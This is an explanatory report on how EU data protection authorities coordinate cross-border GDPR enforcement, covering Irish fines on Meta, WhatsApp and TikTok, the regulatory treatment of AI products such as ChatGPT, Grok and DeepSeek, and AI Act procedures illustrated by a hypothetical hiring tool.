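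The EDPB can tell the lead authority to impose or raise a fine, but it never fines a company itself. If the Irish authority rejected the woman's complaint, the Austrian authority would formally adopt the rejection so that she could challenge it in an Austrian court.

The lead authority does not handle every case. Another national authority can handle a complaint that substantially affects people only in its own state, unless the lead authority takes it over. A company with no establishment in the EU has no lead authority, so each national authority can act against it. Public bodies answer only to the authority in their own state.

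An authority that cannot wait for the lead authority can use Article 66 to take measures on its own territory for up to three months. It can then ask for an urgent ruling, which the EDPB must give within two weeks of receiving a complete file, according to the EDPB's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). In July 2023 Norway, which applies the GDPR although outside the EU, temporarily banned Meta from targeting adverts based on people's behaviour without their consent. That October the EDPB told Ireland to impose a lasting ban across the European Economic Area (EEA), made up of the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein.

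Hamburg had less success in 2021, when it banned Facebook from using WhatsApp data and the EDPB refused to make the ban permanent. Article 66 therefore helps against a slow lead authority only when another authority can show that the matter is urgent.

### Meta's data transfers to the United States

The largest GDPR fine stems from a complaint made in June 2013, before the GDPR existed. Max Schrems, then an Austrian law student, asked the Irish authority to stop Facebook from sending his data to the United States, where intelligence agencies could obtain it. The complaint led to two judgments by the EU's Court of Justice. In the second, on 16 July 2020, the Court struck down the arrangement that many companies used for such transfers and held that they could use standard contracts instead only if the data remained adequately protected.

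The Irish Data Protection Commission then opened an inquiry of its own. Compliance Chief 360's *Meta Fined a Record $1.3 Billion for EU Data Protection Violations* and the Irish authority's statement, reposted in PogoWasRight's *Meta fined record $1.3 billion for violating EU privacy rules*, give the dates:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| August 2020 | Ireland opens the inquiry, which the Irish High Court then pauses |
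| May 2021 | The court proceedings end and the inquiry can continue |
| July 2022 | Ireland completes a draft that would suspend the transfers but not fine Meta |
| 13 April 2023 | The EDPB rules on the objections |
| 12 May 2023 | Ireland fines Meta €1.2 billion and gives it five months to suspend future transfers |

Most of the 47 authorities concerned accepted the draft, but four objected that Meta should also pay a fine. (There are more authorities than countries because Germany's Länder have their own.) Ireland considered a fine on top of the suspension disproportionate and did not accept the objections. One objection would have been enough to send the case to the EDPB, so a small minority can reopen a decision that most authorities support.

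The dispute was about the sanction, not whether Meta had broken the law. According to the EDPB's *Binding Decision 1/2023 on the dispute submitted by the Irish SA* (2023), the main questions were whether to add a fine and an order covering data Meta had already transferred. The EDPB required both. It told Ireland to start calculating the fine at between 20% and 100% of the legal maximum, and Ireland then chose the amount.

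The order to suspend transfers had less effect than the size of the fine suggests. In July 2023, before the five months were up, the Commission eased Meta's obligations by approving a new framework for sending data to the United States, as ISW Legal's *Meta hit with record €1.2 billion fine over EU–US data transfers* (2023) explains. Meta also challenged the EDPB's ruling in the EU's General Court, and the EDPB's annual report lists the case as ongoing.

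Almost ten years passed between Schrems's complaint and the fine. The GDPR inquiry took 33 months of that time, and court proceedings in Ireland delayed it for much of the first nine months.

### Fines that the EDPB raised

The WhatsApp case was the first in which the EDPB had a large fine increased. In December 2018, Ireland opened an inquiry into whether WhatsApp told people clearly enough how it used their data. Two years later, it proposed a fine of between €30 million and €50 million. The EDPB found further breaches and required Ireland to reconsider the amount, taking into account the whole Facebook group's turnover. The final fine was €225 million (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-97/23 P*, 2026).

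The EDPB went further in two cases about targeted advertising. On the day the GDPR took effect, noyb, a privacy group Schrems founded, complained that Facebook and Instagram forced users to accept such advertising. In its draft decisions, Ireland accepted Meta's argument that the company needed the data to fulfil its contract with users. The EDPB rejected this and told Ireland to raise the fines. Facebook's rose from a proposed €28–36 million to €210 million, and Instagram's came to €180 million.

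| Case | Complaint or inquiry | Draft to other authorities | Final decision | Irish proposal | Final fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, targeted advertising | May 2018 | October 2021 | December 2022 | €28–36 million | €210 million |
| WhatsApp, information for users | December 2018 | December 2020 | August 2021 | €30–50 million | €225 million |
| Facebook, transfers to the US | August 2020 | July 2022 | May 2023 | No fine | €1.2 billion |
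| TikTok, transfers to China | September 2021 | February 2025 | April 2025 | Accepted without a dispute | €530 million |

In the TikTok case, Ireland found that TikTok had let staff in China access European users' data without ensuring that the data was protected to EU standards. This time the other authorities agreed to the decision, so it did not have to go to the EDPB.

### Fines imposed and fines collected

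Ireland has imposed far more in GDPR fines than any other country. The *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2026) by DLA Piper, an international law firm, puts Ireland's total at €4.04 billion, out of €7.1 billion for the EEA and the United Kingdom. Ireland also imposed eight of the ten largest fines.

The ranking changes completely if it is based on the number of fines or on fines per case. The figures below come from DLA Piper, the EDPB and noyb's *Data Protection Day* (2025), an analysis of the authorities' own statistics. A dash marks a figure these sources do not report.

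| Country | Total fines, 2018 to January 2026 | Fines in 2025 | Number of fines in 2025 | Share of cases ending in a fine, 2018–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | €4.04 billion | €530.8 million | 4 | 0.26% |
| France | €1.1 billion | €486.9 million | 84 | 0.10% |
| Luxembourg | €746.6 million | €0.2 million | 7 | – |
| Netherlands | – | €1.2 million | 4 | 0.03% |
| Slovakia | – | €0.5 million | 542 | 6.84% |

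The average across all countries was 1.3%. Slovakia's authority is the most likely to impose a fine, but its average fine in 2025 was under €900. Ireland's total in fines for that year came almost entirely from TikTok. Its other three fines, all on Irish public bodies, totalled €773,000.

France's totals are a poor guide to the one-stop-shop because DLA Piper could not separate GDPR fines from those under other privacy laws. Fines on Google and the clothing retailer Shein made up €475 million of the French total for 2025, but both were for breaking cookie rules, which have no lead authority.

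Most of the money Ireland has imposed in fines remains uncollected while court proceedings continue. Under Irish law, a court must confirm every GDPR fine before the Data Protection Commission (DPC) can collect it, and Ireland's AI law repeats this requirement. The DPC collected €125,000 in 2025, from a single education body, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). It imposed more than 4,000 times that amount in the same year. TikTok, LinkedIn and Meta were contesting Irish decisions in court.

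Use of the mechanism has grown. By November 2023 the authorities had registered almost 2,400 cross-border cases, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Does the GDPR Need Fixing?*, which summarises the Commission's second GDPR review. In 2025 the EDPB counted another 414, up from 350 the year before, and the authorities adopted 572 final decisions under Article 60. These totals mix small complaints about deleted accounts with inquiries that affect hundreds of millions of people, so they are a poor measure of how well the mechanism deals with large companies.

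### The case against Ireland and Luxembourg

Critics accuse the two countries that host most of the large technology companies of holding up enforcement for everyone else. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) calculated in *ICCL's 2023 DPA report* (2023) that eight companies accounted for 87% of the cross-border complaints sent to Ireland. The Irish authority had closed 83% of such complaints by "amicable resolution", in which the company satisfies the complainant without a ruling on whether it broke the law. The ICCL argued that the EDPB's guidelines advise against using this method for repeat offenders or for problems likely to affect many people.

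It also calculated that the EDPB had overruled three quarters of Ireland's decisions in EU cases. That percentage is based on few decisions, and the Irish Times' *Three quarters of Irish data watchdog's data privacy decisions since 2018 overruled* (2023) reports that leaving out three of them would raise it to 88%. The EDPB can also overrule Ireland on only part of a case, as it did with Meta's transfers.

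The privacy group noyb (2023) complained mainly about time and paperwork. Its first three complaints took more than four and a half years to decide, and a simple legal question could produce a file of over 5,000 pages. Regulators were impatient too. In 2021 Ulrich Kelber, then Germany's federal data protection commissioner, told members of the European Parliament that his office had sent the Irish regulator more than 50 complaints about WhatsApp and that the regulator had closed none.

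Luxembourg's data protection authority is the lead regulator for Amazon, which it fined €746 million in 2021. Its other GDPR fines since 2018 total about half a million euros. An administrative court upheld the Amazon fine in March 2025. Luxembourg's secrecy rules prevent the authority from publishing details of individual cases, so outsiders cannot easily judge whether it was lenient with other companies.

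In its 2020 review, the Commission treated the problem as one of resources. *Ireland, Luxembourg Lag in Support for Policing EU Data Privacy Compliance* (Insurance Journal, 2020) reported that the Commission thought the Irish and Luxembourg authorities might need more money and staff than their countries' populations would suggest. The ICCL disagreed that resources were the cause, pointing out that data protection authorities across the EU had a combined budget of more than €320 million in 2022.

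That total does not show whether the Irish authority had enough resources. In 2025 it had a budget of €29.1 million and 295 staff. It received 16,160 new cases of all kinds that year, 45% more than in 2024, and had 87 formal inquiries open at the end of the year, 53 of them cross-border. The Dutch authority, which is the lead authority for far fewer of the largest companies, had a budget of almost €37 million in 2023. But it imposed less than €2 million in fines that year, so a larger budget does not guarantee more sanctions.

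### Ireland's defence

The simplest defence of Ireland's record is its caseload. Ireland has received 2,189 cross-border complaints since 2018. It was the lead authority for 1,927 of them and had closed 79% of those by the end of 2025. Two thirds of the complaints it led on came through other authorities. Many of these complaints are small. Someone who has lost access to an account may prefer an amicable resolution, which can return their data within weeks, to waiting years for a formal decision.

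Companies also have a right to see and answer the case against them, and the largest ones use it fully. In 2018 a Facebook user asked Meta for information that its automated tools did not provide, and complained when Meta refused. Ireland's data protection authority sent out a preliminary draft decision in October 2025. Two months later Meta challenged it in court, before the case had reached the stage at which other authorities could comment.

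Litigation can continue after the regulator's final decision. The Irish data protection authority ordered TikTok to make its data transfers to China comply with the GDPR within six months or suspend them. TikTok told the Irish High Court that this would mean relocating thousands of staff and spending billions of dollars. In November 2025 the court suspended the orders until it decided TikTok's appeal, on condition that TikTok gave users more information. The authority appealed to the Supreme Court.

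Seven years after the GDPR took effect, Irish judges were still working out what kind of appeal a fined company could bring. In LinkedIn's appeal against a €310 million fine, the High Court first had to consider basic questions about Irish law, including whether a company can use evidence in court that it never showed the regulator. Meta wanted the court to examine the same questions in two of its own appeals, but the court refused to duplicate the work.

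A company can also mislead the regulator. TikTok told the Irish inquiry that it did not store European users' data in China, then admitted in April 2025 that it had stored some there. By then the Irish regulator had sent its draft decision to the other authorities. It limited the decision to remote access and opened a second inquiry into the storage.

These explanations account for much, but not all, of the delay. Ireland chose its own procedures for many years, and other authorities had little power to speed them up. Court challenges also do not explain why Ireland originally proposed no fine for Meta's transfers.

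### Leniency or delay?

Delay is easier to prove than leniency. In all four cases in the table above, most of the time passed before the Irish authority shared a draft with other authorities: 24 of about 32 months for WhatsApp, 23 of 33 for Meta's transfers, 41 of 55 for Facebook's advertising and 41 of 43 for TikTok. Disputes between authorities added months rather than years.

Ireland's backlog of cross-border complaints is still growing. Its data protection authority received 315 valid complaints in 2025 and closed 208, although that was 43% more than in 2024. Other authorities are also slow. In 2023 noyb reported that more than 85% of its roughly 800 cases across Europe were undecided, and it described procedural problems in 11 countries, including Austria, France and Germany.

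There is also good evidence that Ireland was too lenient in its early large cases, at least by the standard of its peers. The EDPB multiplied two proposed fines more than fourfold and imposed one where Ireland had proposed none. The Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and transfer cases account for about €1.8 billion of Ireland's €4.04 billion in fines, and most of that sum was imposed only because other authorities objected.

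But Ireland's total is still large without noyb's two biggest cases, and noyb exaggerates when it writes that little remains. By noyb's figures, Ireland imposed about €2.9 billion in fines from 2018 to 2023. Subtracting the €1.6 billion from those two cases leaves about €1.3 billion, more than France's total up to January 2026. Ireland added the LinkedIn and TikTok fines after 2023.

The law firm McCann FitzGerald notes that the EDPB adopted no binding decisions in 2025, for the second year in a row, and sees this as progress in building consensus. That is plausible, because the EDPB's earlier rulings and its 2023 guidelines on calculating fines gave Ireland a clearer idea of what its peers would accept. In 2025, for example, one authority objected to an Irish draft decision about a user's deleted Microsoft account, and the two agreed on a revised version. The lack of disputes could also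 mean that authorities have become less willing to object, but the large fines against LinkedIn and TikTok make this less likely.

However, Ireland settled 163 of the 208 ordinary cross-border complaints it closed in 2025, or 78%, which is close to the rate the ICCL criticised. It issued formal decisions in six, none of which imposed a fine. In four it reprimanded the company, once also ordering it to change its practices, and in two it found no breach.

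In noyb's comparison, the French and Dutch authorities fined an even smaller share of their cases than Ireland's did, although neither has Ireland's reputation for leniency towards technology companies. Ireland's low share therefore need not mean special treatment for companies based there. These percentages are rough because authorities do not yet count cases in the same way. The EDPB has begun a project to make their statistics comparable.

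A long delay can benefit a company as much as a low fine. During the four and a half years that noyb's complaint was pending, Facebook kept using its contract with users to justify targeted advertising. The eventual €210 million fine was small for a business that earned tens of billions a year from advertising. Users who left Facebook before the ruling would have gained nothing from it.

### How courts have changed the balance

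A Belgian case tested whether another authority could act when the lead authority was slow. In 2015 Belgium's privacy regulator sued Facebook in a Belgian court for tracking people's browsing, including that of people without Facebook accounts. After the GDPR took effect, Facebook argued that only the Irish regulator, as lead authority, could act. In June 2021 the Court of Justice held in *Facebook Belgium* (C-645/19) that other authorities can take a company to court over cross-border data processing, but only where the GDPR allows them to act, such as in local or urgent cases.

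On balance, the judgment confirmed the one-stop-shop. An authority cannot start a case just because it thinks the lead authority is too slow. However, the Court held that the lead must cooperate sincerely and may not ignore the other authorities' views. If the lead fails to answer a formal request for help within a month, the authority that asked can take temporary measures in its own country, which the GDPR presumes to be urgent.

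A second judgment strengthened the EDPB. In December 2022 the EDPB had told Ireland to carry out new investigations into whether Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp used sensitive data, such as data on health or political opinions. Ireland sued, arguing that the EDPB could settle disputes about a draft decision but could not tell a national authority what else to investigate. The General Court dismissed the case in January 2025. If another authority objects, a lead authority therefore cannot avoid a difficult question by leaving it out of its inquiry.

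The most recent change helps companies challenge EDPB decisions. WhatsApp tried to challenge the EDPB's 2021 decision directly, but the General Court held that it could only challenge Ireland's final decision in an Irish court. On 10 February 2026, the Court of Justice of the European Union overturned that ruling in *WhatsApp v EDPB* (C-97/23 P). It reasoned that the EDPB's decision directly changed WhatsApp's legal position because Ireland had to follow it and had no discretion over the result. The case went back to the General Court, which must now decide whether WhatsApp broke the GDPR.

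WhatsApp called the EDPB an "unelected authority" and welcomed the chance to hold it to account, according to The Irish Times' *WhatsApp wins right to challenge €225m Irish privacy fine* (2026). The judgment is fair to companies, because an Irish court cannot overturn a decision of an EU body. But it lets a company fight the same fine both in Luxembourg, against the EDPB, and in Ireland, against the final decision. The EDPB listed seven other pending actions by Meta, WhatsApp and TikTok against its binding decisions, and all seven should now get a ruling on the merits if they meet the same conditions.

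### Deadlines from 2027

The EU has also tried to fix the delays by legislation. Matheson's *New era for cross-border GDPR enforcement* traces Regulation (EU) 2025/2518 to complaints about slow handling and inconsistent national procedures. It entered into force on 1 January 2026 but applies only from 2 April 2027. Its main changes are:

- **Time limits.** An ordinary investigation should take no more than 15 months, and the lead can extend this by up to 12 months in a complex case. A simpler procedure for straightforward cases has a limit of 12 months.
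- **Admissibility.** All authorities must use the same criteria to decide whether they can accept a cross-border complaint, so it no longer matters in which state somebody files it.
- **The right to be heard.** Companies and complainants can see preliminary findings and respond to them. If a revised draft raises new points, the complainant gets another three to six weeks to comment, according to McCann FitzGerald's *New Regulation to Streamline Cross-Border GDPR Enforcement*.
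- **Early resolution.** An authority can close a complaint early if the alleged breach has stopped. Mondaq's *Looking forward to GDPR enforcement* adds that the complainant can object.

If the time limits had applied to earlier cases, Ireland would have needed the extension to finish its draft decisions on WhatsApp and Meta's data transfers, and would have missed even the extended limit for TikTok and Facebook's advertising. But the regulation cannot shorten a lawsuit, and the TikTok and LinkedIn appeals show that much of the delay now comes after the final decision.

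Early resolution could also work against the regulation's purpose. It spares authorities from investigating problems that companies have already fixed, but it may encourage companies to fix a problem only for the people who complain. Suppose a dating app ignores every request to delete a profile until a regulator writes to it. If the app then deletes only the complainant's profile and the authority closes the complaint, thousands of other former users are no better off. The complainant's right to object is a weak safeguard because she has little reason to use it once her own profile is deleted.

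The new limits do not apply to investigations already open when the regulation takes effect, so Ireland's existing backlog stays under the old rules. The earliest 15-month deadline for an ordinary investigation under the new rules is in July 2028, or July 2029 if extended.

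## How data protection authorities treated the same AI products differently

Data protection authorities have reached very different results when applying the GDPR to the same AI product. The results depended in large part on whether the company had an EU establishment, and therefore a lead authority, when the authorities acted.

| Product | Lead authority | Main measures | Position in December 2026 |
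|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | None until 15 February 2024, then Ireland | Italian block in 2023; Italian fine of €15 million in 2024 | Fine annulled |
| Meta's AI models | Ireland | Pause in 2024 at Ireland's request | Training since May 2025, neither approved nor banned |
| DeepSeek | None | Italian ban in January 2025 | Ban still in force in March 2026, the latest date for which the position is clear |
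| Clearview AI | None | Fines in four member states | Apparently unpaid |
| Grok | Ireland | Court action in 2024; inquiries in 2025 and 2026 | No Irish decision appears to have followed |

### ChatGPT: a four-week block and a fine that failed

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, when the company had no EU establishment. On 20 March 2023 a fault let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later Italy's authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI suspended the service in Italy. The Garante lifted the order in April on condition that OpenAI made changes, and ChatGPT returned on 28 April, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* (2026).

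Within weeks, the block led OpenAI to introduce a privacy notice, a way to opt out of training and an age check (Cross-Border Data Forum, *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe*, 2026).

Authorities in Spain, Poland, France and several German Länder opened investigations but did not block ChatGPT. In April 2023 the EDPB set up a task force. Its mandate, set out in the EDPB's *Report of the work undertaken by the ChatGPT Taskforce* (2024), was to exchange information, coordinate public statements and list questions that needed a common approach, but the task force could not decide cases.

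The task force published only preliminary views, in May 2024. *AI, ChatGPT and the EDPB*, a summary by the law firm William Fry, highlights two that went against OpenAI. The company could not make users responsible for the personal data they typed in, and warning users that answers might be false was not enough to satisfy the GDPR's accuracy principle.

The Garante went further on its own. In a decision dated 2 November 2024 and published that December, it fined OpenAI €15 million for five failings:

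- not reporting the March 2023 data breach to the Garante
- not identifying a legal basis before training its models on personal data
- not telling people clearly enough how it used their data
- having no system to check users' ages
- not running an information campaign that the Garante had ordered in 2023

It also ordered a new six-month campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and the internet. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) called the fine the first for generative AI under the GDPR. ThePrint reported that OpenAI complained the fine was nearly twenty times its Italian revenue in the period. That comparison has limited relevance because the GDPR bases its maximum fines on worldwide turnover.

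### Who could decide the Italian case?

OpenAI's Irish subsidiary had existed since 24 March 2023, but Ireland's DPC did not recognise it as the company's EU establishment until 15 February 2024. By then Italy's Garante had formally charged OpenAI but had not reached a decision.

The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches that had ended before the Irish authority became the lead. It sent the Irish authority its files on the breaches it considered ongoing. OpenAI replied that the whole case should have gone to Ireland.

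The Rome court, Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026), agreed with OpenAI on 18 March 2026 and annulled the decision. It relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion under which a pending case passes to a new lead authority unless the original authority has adopted a final decision. The EDPB had written that the problem arises "mainly" with continuing breaches, and the court took this to mean that the opinion also covered completed ones. It added that the Garante's distinction would force judges to examine the merits of a case before knowing whether the authority had the power to decide it.

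The court's reading fits the wording of the 2019 opinion, but the Garante's position had some basis. The task force had written in a footnote to its 2024 report that pending proceedings over continuing infringements should go to the lead authority, and it did not say the same about completed infringements.

Under the court's interpretation, a company under investigation can change its regulator by opening an EU establishment before the decision is final. According to PPC Land (2026), a marketing trade publication, this gives companies an incentive to set up in the country with the slowest authority. There is no proof that OpenAI created its subsidiary for this reason. It did so six days before the Italian block, and the court made no finding about its motives.

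Because the Garante lacked competence, the court never considered whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR. Days earlier, Luxembourg's Administrative Court had annulled the €746 million fine on Amazon that a lower court had upheld in 2025. The judges largely accepted the findings against Amazon but faulted the regulator for not properly assessing fault and proportionality, so the regulator can reconsider the penalty. In OpenAI's case, neither the fine nor the findings still stand.

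The Rome court noted that other authorities had already passed their ChatGPT files to Ireland. As of March 2026, none had published a final decision on the product's launch, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum. Ireland's Data Protection Commission announced three new inquiries in 2025, none of which concerned OpenAI. The Garante does not appear to have appealed, so the questions it raised about ChatGPT's first months may never be answered.

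### Meta: a pause, an opinion and a launch

In mid-2024 Meta announced that it would train its AI models on adults' public posts on Facebook and Instagram in the EU. It relied on "legitimate interests", a legal basis that requires no consent but gives people a right to object. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) asked Meta to wait, and Meta paused the plan in June. That September the DPC asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) for a common position on AI models.

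The answer, Opinion 28/2024, followed in December. It covers three questions:

- **Is a trained model anonymous?** Not automatically. The chance of extracting personal data from the model, or of obtaining it through ordinary prompts, must be insignificant. Authorities have to check this case by case.
- **Can legitimate interests justify training?** Yes, if the company has a lawful and specific interest, needs the personal data to pursue it, and does not override people's rights. What people could reasonably expect matters, as do safeguards such as an easy way to object.
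- **What if the training was unlawful?** A company that uses somebody else's model should check how its developer made it. If the model is truly anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to its operation. Authorities can order a developer to delete unlawfully used data or, in serious cases, the model itself.

In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority argued that a language model itself stores no personal data, which would have put the finished model outside the GDPR. In its first answer, the EDPB did not accept that as a general rule.

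On the second question, the EDPB left the balancing to each authority, so two authorities could both follow the opinion and still disagree about Meta. The opinion also did not cover the GDPR's special rules on sensitive data, which later became the hardest issue in Germany.

Meta sent the DPC revised plans in February 2025. The company notified users again, gave them more time, simplified the objection form, and added measures to remove identifying details from the training data and filter the models' output. Training began on 27 May 2025, according to Taylor Wessing (2025).

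Meta's safeguards improved between its first proposal and the final conditions, but it still trained on public posts without asking for consent and included people by default. The Cross-Border Data Forum's claim that the final conditions "bore little resemblance" to the first proposal therefore overstates the change.

### Engagement instead of decisions

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) says it has "not approved or found compliant" Meta's AI training. It used the same wording about LinkedIn, which reduced the data it planned to use and began training in November 2025. The DPC's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes such supervision as voluntary and separate from formal inquiries. Companies bring their plans to the DPC before launch, and it recommends changes.

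This method is much faster than an inquiry. When OpenAI told the DPC in February 2025 about ChatGPT Agent, a tool that carries out tasks such as booking a restaurant, officials asked for a demonstration of its internal safeguards. OpenAI rewrote its notices to users and launched the tool in July. The TikTok inquiry took more than three years to produce a draft decision.

However, when the lead authority engages with a company and only makes recommendations, the other authorities have no draft decision to object to. The DPC does consult its peers, but an authority that finds the resulting safeguards too weak has to rely on the urgency procedure or persuasion.

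The latest round of engagement also produced a clear legal position. In *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026), published on 4 December, the Data Protection Commission announced that several companies had planned to train models on private messages reached through AI agents but had now committed not to. It said such training breaks the GDPR, partly because the other people in a conversation are unlikely to know that an agent is reading it. The DPC did not name the companies, which makes it difficult for anyone else to check whether they honour their commitments.

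### The German challenge to Meta

Consumer groups can sue under the GDPR without waiting for the lead authority. The consumer association of North Rhine-Westphalia sent Meta a warning letter on 30 April 2025 and applied to the Higher Regional Court in Cologne for an injunction on 12 May. The court refused on 23 May, four days before Meta was due to start training its AI.

Digital Policy Alert's *Cologne Higher Regional Court issued a decision* (2025) reports that the judges, after a preliminary review, found no breach of the GDPR or of the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms. They accepted legitimate interests as the legal basis for Meta's training. The consumer association had argued that Meta had not shown that the training was necessary and proportionate.

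Sensitive data caused more difficulty. The GDPR generally forbids processing it, with an exception for data that people have manifestly made public themselves. According to heise online's *Cologne ruling*, the court applied this exception to users who reveal sensitive data in their own public posts. The exception does not obviously cover a post in which someone mentions a friend's illness. The court thought the prohibition would apply to the friend's data only once he asked Meta to remove it, but was not entirely sure.

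That is the weakest part of the judgment. The friend may not know that the post exists, and the GDPR's ban on using health data applies whether or not anyone makes a request.

The Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) had not made a "positive decision" before the ruling, although the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) wrote that it had. The DPC did not prohibit the training but told Meta to report on its safeguards in October 2025 (Oberlandesgericht Köln, 2025). In its annual report for 2025, the DPC still described Meta's report as due once the company had completed a training run.

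Hamburg's data protection commissioner, who is responsible for Meta within Germany, remained critical. He had prepared to use the GDPR's urgency procedure to ban the training for German users for three months, but he abandoned the plan after the Cologne ruling, arguing that a German measure alone would not settle a European question. The ruling is final, according to Loschelder (2025), but it decided only the request for an injunction and does not bind authorities or courts in other member states.

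### DeepSeek and Clearview AI: everyone can act

DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, became popular in Europe in January 2025. The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, asked the companies behind it what data they collected. They answered that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January the Garante banned them from processing Italian users' data.

Other authorities chose milder measures. The Dutch authority warned people about using the DeepSeek app, and the Irish one requested information. In June 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content, because DeepSeek was sending users' data to China without adequate protection. The two companies then had to decide whether to remove the app from their German stores. The EDPB had meanwhile extended its ChatGPT task force to cover AI enforcement in general,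 but the national measures remained separate.

Clearview AI, a US company, collected billions of photographs from the internet and built a facial recognition service that it sells mainly to police. Authorities agreed that it had no legal basis for using Europeans' faces in this way, but not on the penalty:

| Authority | Year | Penalty or order |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2022 | €20 million |
| Greece | 2022 | €20 million |
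| France | 2022 and 2023 | €20 million, then €5.2 million for ignoring the first decision |
| Austria | 2023 | Order to delete the complainant's data; no fine |
| Netherlands | 2024 | €30.5 million, with up to €5.1 million more if it did not comply |

Clearview has been fined €95.7 million so far, not counting the extra Dutch penalty, and does not appear to have paid any of it. The company has maintained that it has no place of business in the EU and that the GDPR does not apply. It has no obvious assets in Europe to seize, and American courts do not normally collect fines for foreign regulators. The Dutch authority considered whether it could hold Clearview's directors personally liable. In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against the company and its managers, partly because the fines had achieved so little.

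In principle, a company without an EU establishment is therefore more exposed than Meta, which normally faces one decision. In practice, the authorities' influence depends on how much the company stands to lose. OpenAI wanted to keep its Italian users, so it changed its product within weeks. Clearview had little business left to protect in Europe, so a ban had almost no effect on it.

Even a single authority's fines can vary widely. In July 2026 the Garante fined the US company behind Character.AI, a service for chatting with virtual characters, €158,000. According to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*, the company had given users inadequate information, assessed the risks late, protected minors poorly and been late in appointing the EU representative that foreign companies need. The Garante had found several similar failings at OpenAI, but fined it about 95 times as much. OpenAI's size and the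 additional violations it was charged with probably explain much of the gap. Someone comparing an Italian fine with, say, a Dutch one could easily mistake this kind of variation for a difference between countries.

### Grok: one lead authority and several laws

In the summer of 2024, X was using Europeans' public posts to train Grok, the chatbot made by its sister company xAI. The DPC treated X differently from Meta, which had agreed to wait before it started training. Because X was already processing the data, the DPC made an urgent application to the Irish High Court in August. It was the first time a lead authority had used this power in a case about AI.

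X agreed to permanently stop using the posts from 7 May to 1 August 2024, and the case ended in September. The agreement did not settle whether X could train on other posts, and in April 2025 the DPC opened a formal inquiry into that question. The inquiry is examining whether the training was lawful, whether X could use posts for this new purpose and whether X told users enough, according to McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025*.

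The second inquiry concerns what Grok produces. Around the start of 2026, the media reported that users were prompting it to make sexualised images of real people, including children. On 17 February the Data Protection Commission (2026) announced that it would examine whether X had a legal basis for this use of personal data, had built in data protection from the start and had assessed the risks beforehand.

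The European Commission had already opened its own investigation in January under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms (Law Society Gazette, *DPC launches probe into X's Grok images*, 2026). The Commission supervises the largest platforms directly under that law, so it does not need to wait for a national authority. Paris prosecutors had also searched X's French offices in early February, as part of a criminal investigation that included Grok.

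This parallel action came mainly under laws other than the GDPR, because the one-stop-shop sends cross-border GDPR cases against X to Ireland. The Commission can examine whether X reduced the risks that Grok created for its users, while the DPC has to decide whether X lawfully processed the data of the people in the pictures. Because these are different legal questions, the two authorities could reach different conclusions about X's compliance and both be applying the law correctly.

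### Where the differences came from

Most of the visible differences arose because there was no lead authority. When ChatGPT was blocked in Italy but available in France, the French authority was still investigating and had not found it lawful. Authorities also responded to DeepSeek with bans, warnings or requests for information before any of them had fully decided the case.

When a lead authority is slow, people in different states are treated alike, but all of them may wait years for a decision. Ireland's pace on Grok, for example, affects users in Rome as much as users in Dublin. The Rome judgment replaced unequal treatment of ChatGPT with the same shared delay. Delay matters more than usual for AI training because removing someone's data from a finished model is much harder than leaving it out.

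Disagreement about the law itself was rarer in these cases. The disputes were over whether a model contains personal data, how far the GDPR protects sensitive details in other people's posts, and which authority could punish OpenAI for old breaches. On the last two questions, the authorities disagreed mainly with courts, which the EDPB cannot coordinate.

In the five cases, no two authorities fully examined the same conduct and reached opposite conclusions on whether it was lawful. The closest to a direct comparison is Clearview, where Austria's authority agreed with the others about the breach but did not impose a fine.

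## Who decides when an AI system is sold across borders

Under the AI Act, any member state's market surveillance authority can act against a system on its own market, wherever the provider is based. This differs from the GDPR, which gives a company a lead authority based on where it has its EU headquarters. If authorities disagree about whether the system may stay on sale, the Commission decides. The main exception is that the EU's AI Office alone supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

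### A hiring tool made in Estonia and used in Germany

In a hypothetical case, a firm in Tallinn launches a hiring tool in January 2028, a month after the high-risk duties begin. National authorities supervise the tool because it runs on another company's language model. A logistics company in Hamburg buys the tool, and a rejected applicant complains to Germany's Federal Network Agency that the tool gives lower scores to people with Turkish surnames.

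The agency does not have to pass the case to Estonia or wait for its opinion. It follows the procedure on the European Commission's *Article 79* page:

1. **Evaluation.** If the agency has sufficient reason to think that the tool endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must check it against all the Act's requirements. Because this case concerns discrimination, it must also inform the German bodies that protect fundamental rights and cooperate with them.
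2. **Order to correct.** If the tool breaks the rules, the agency orders the firm to correct, withdraw or recall it.
3. **First notice.** If the breach extends beyond Germany, the agency tells the Commission and the other member states what it found and what it ordered. The firm must correct the tool everywhere in the EU, not only in Germany.
4. **Provisional measures.** If the firm does not do enough in time, the agency must restrict or ban the tool on the German market. It sends the Commission and the other states a second notice, which includes the firm's arguments.
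5. **Objections.** Any other state's authority can object to the ban, and so can the Commission. If nobody does, the ban counts as justified and the other authorities must restrict the tool as well.

An objection sends the dispute to the European Commission, which consults the German agency and the firm and then decides whether the ban is justified (European Commission, *Article 81*). If it is, every member state must restrict the tool; otherwise, Germany must lift the ban.

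| Step | Limit for most breaches | Limit for prohibited practices | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | None | None | Ends on 4 September 2028 with an order |
| Correction | 15 working days at most | 15 working days at most | 25 September 2028 |
| German ban and second notice | "Without undue delay" for the notice | The same | 4 October 2028 |
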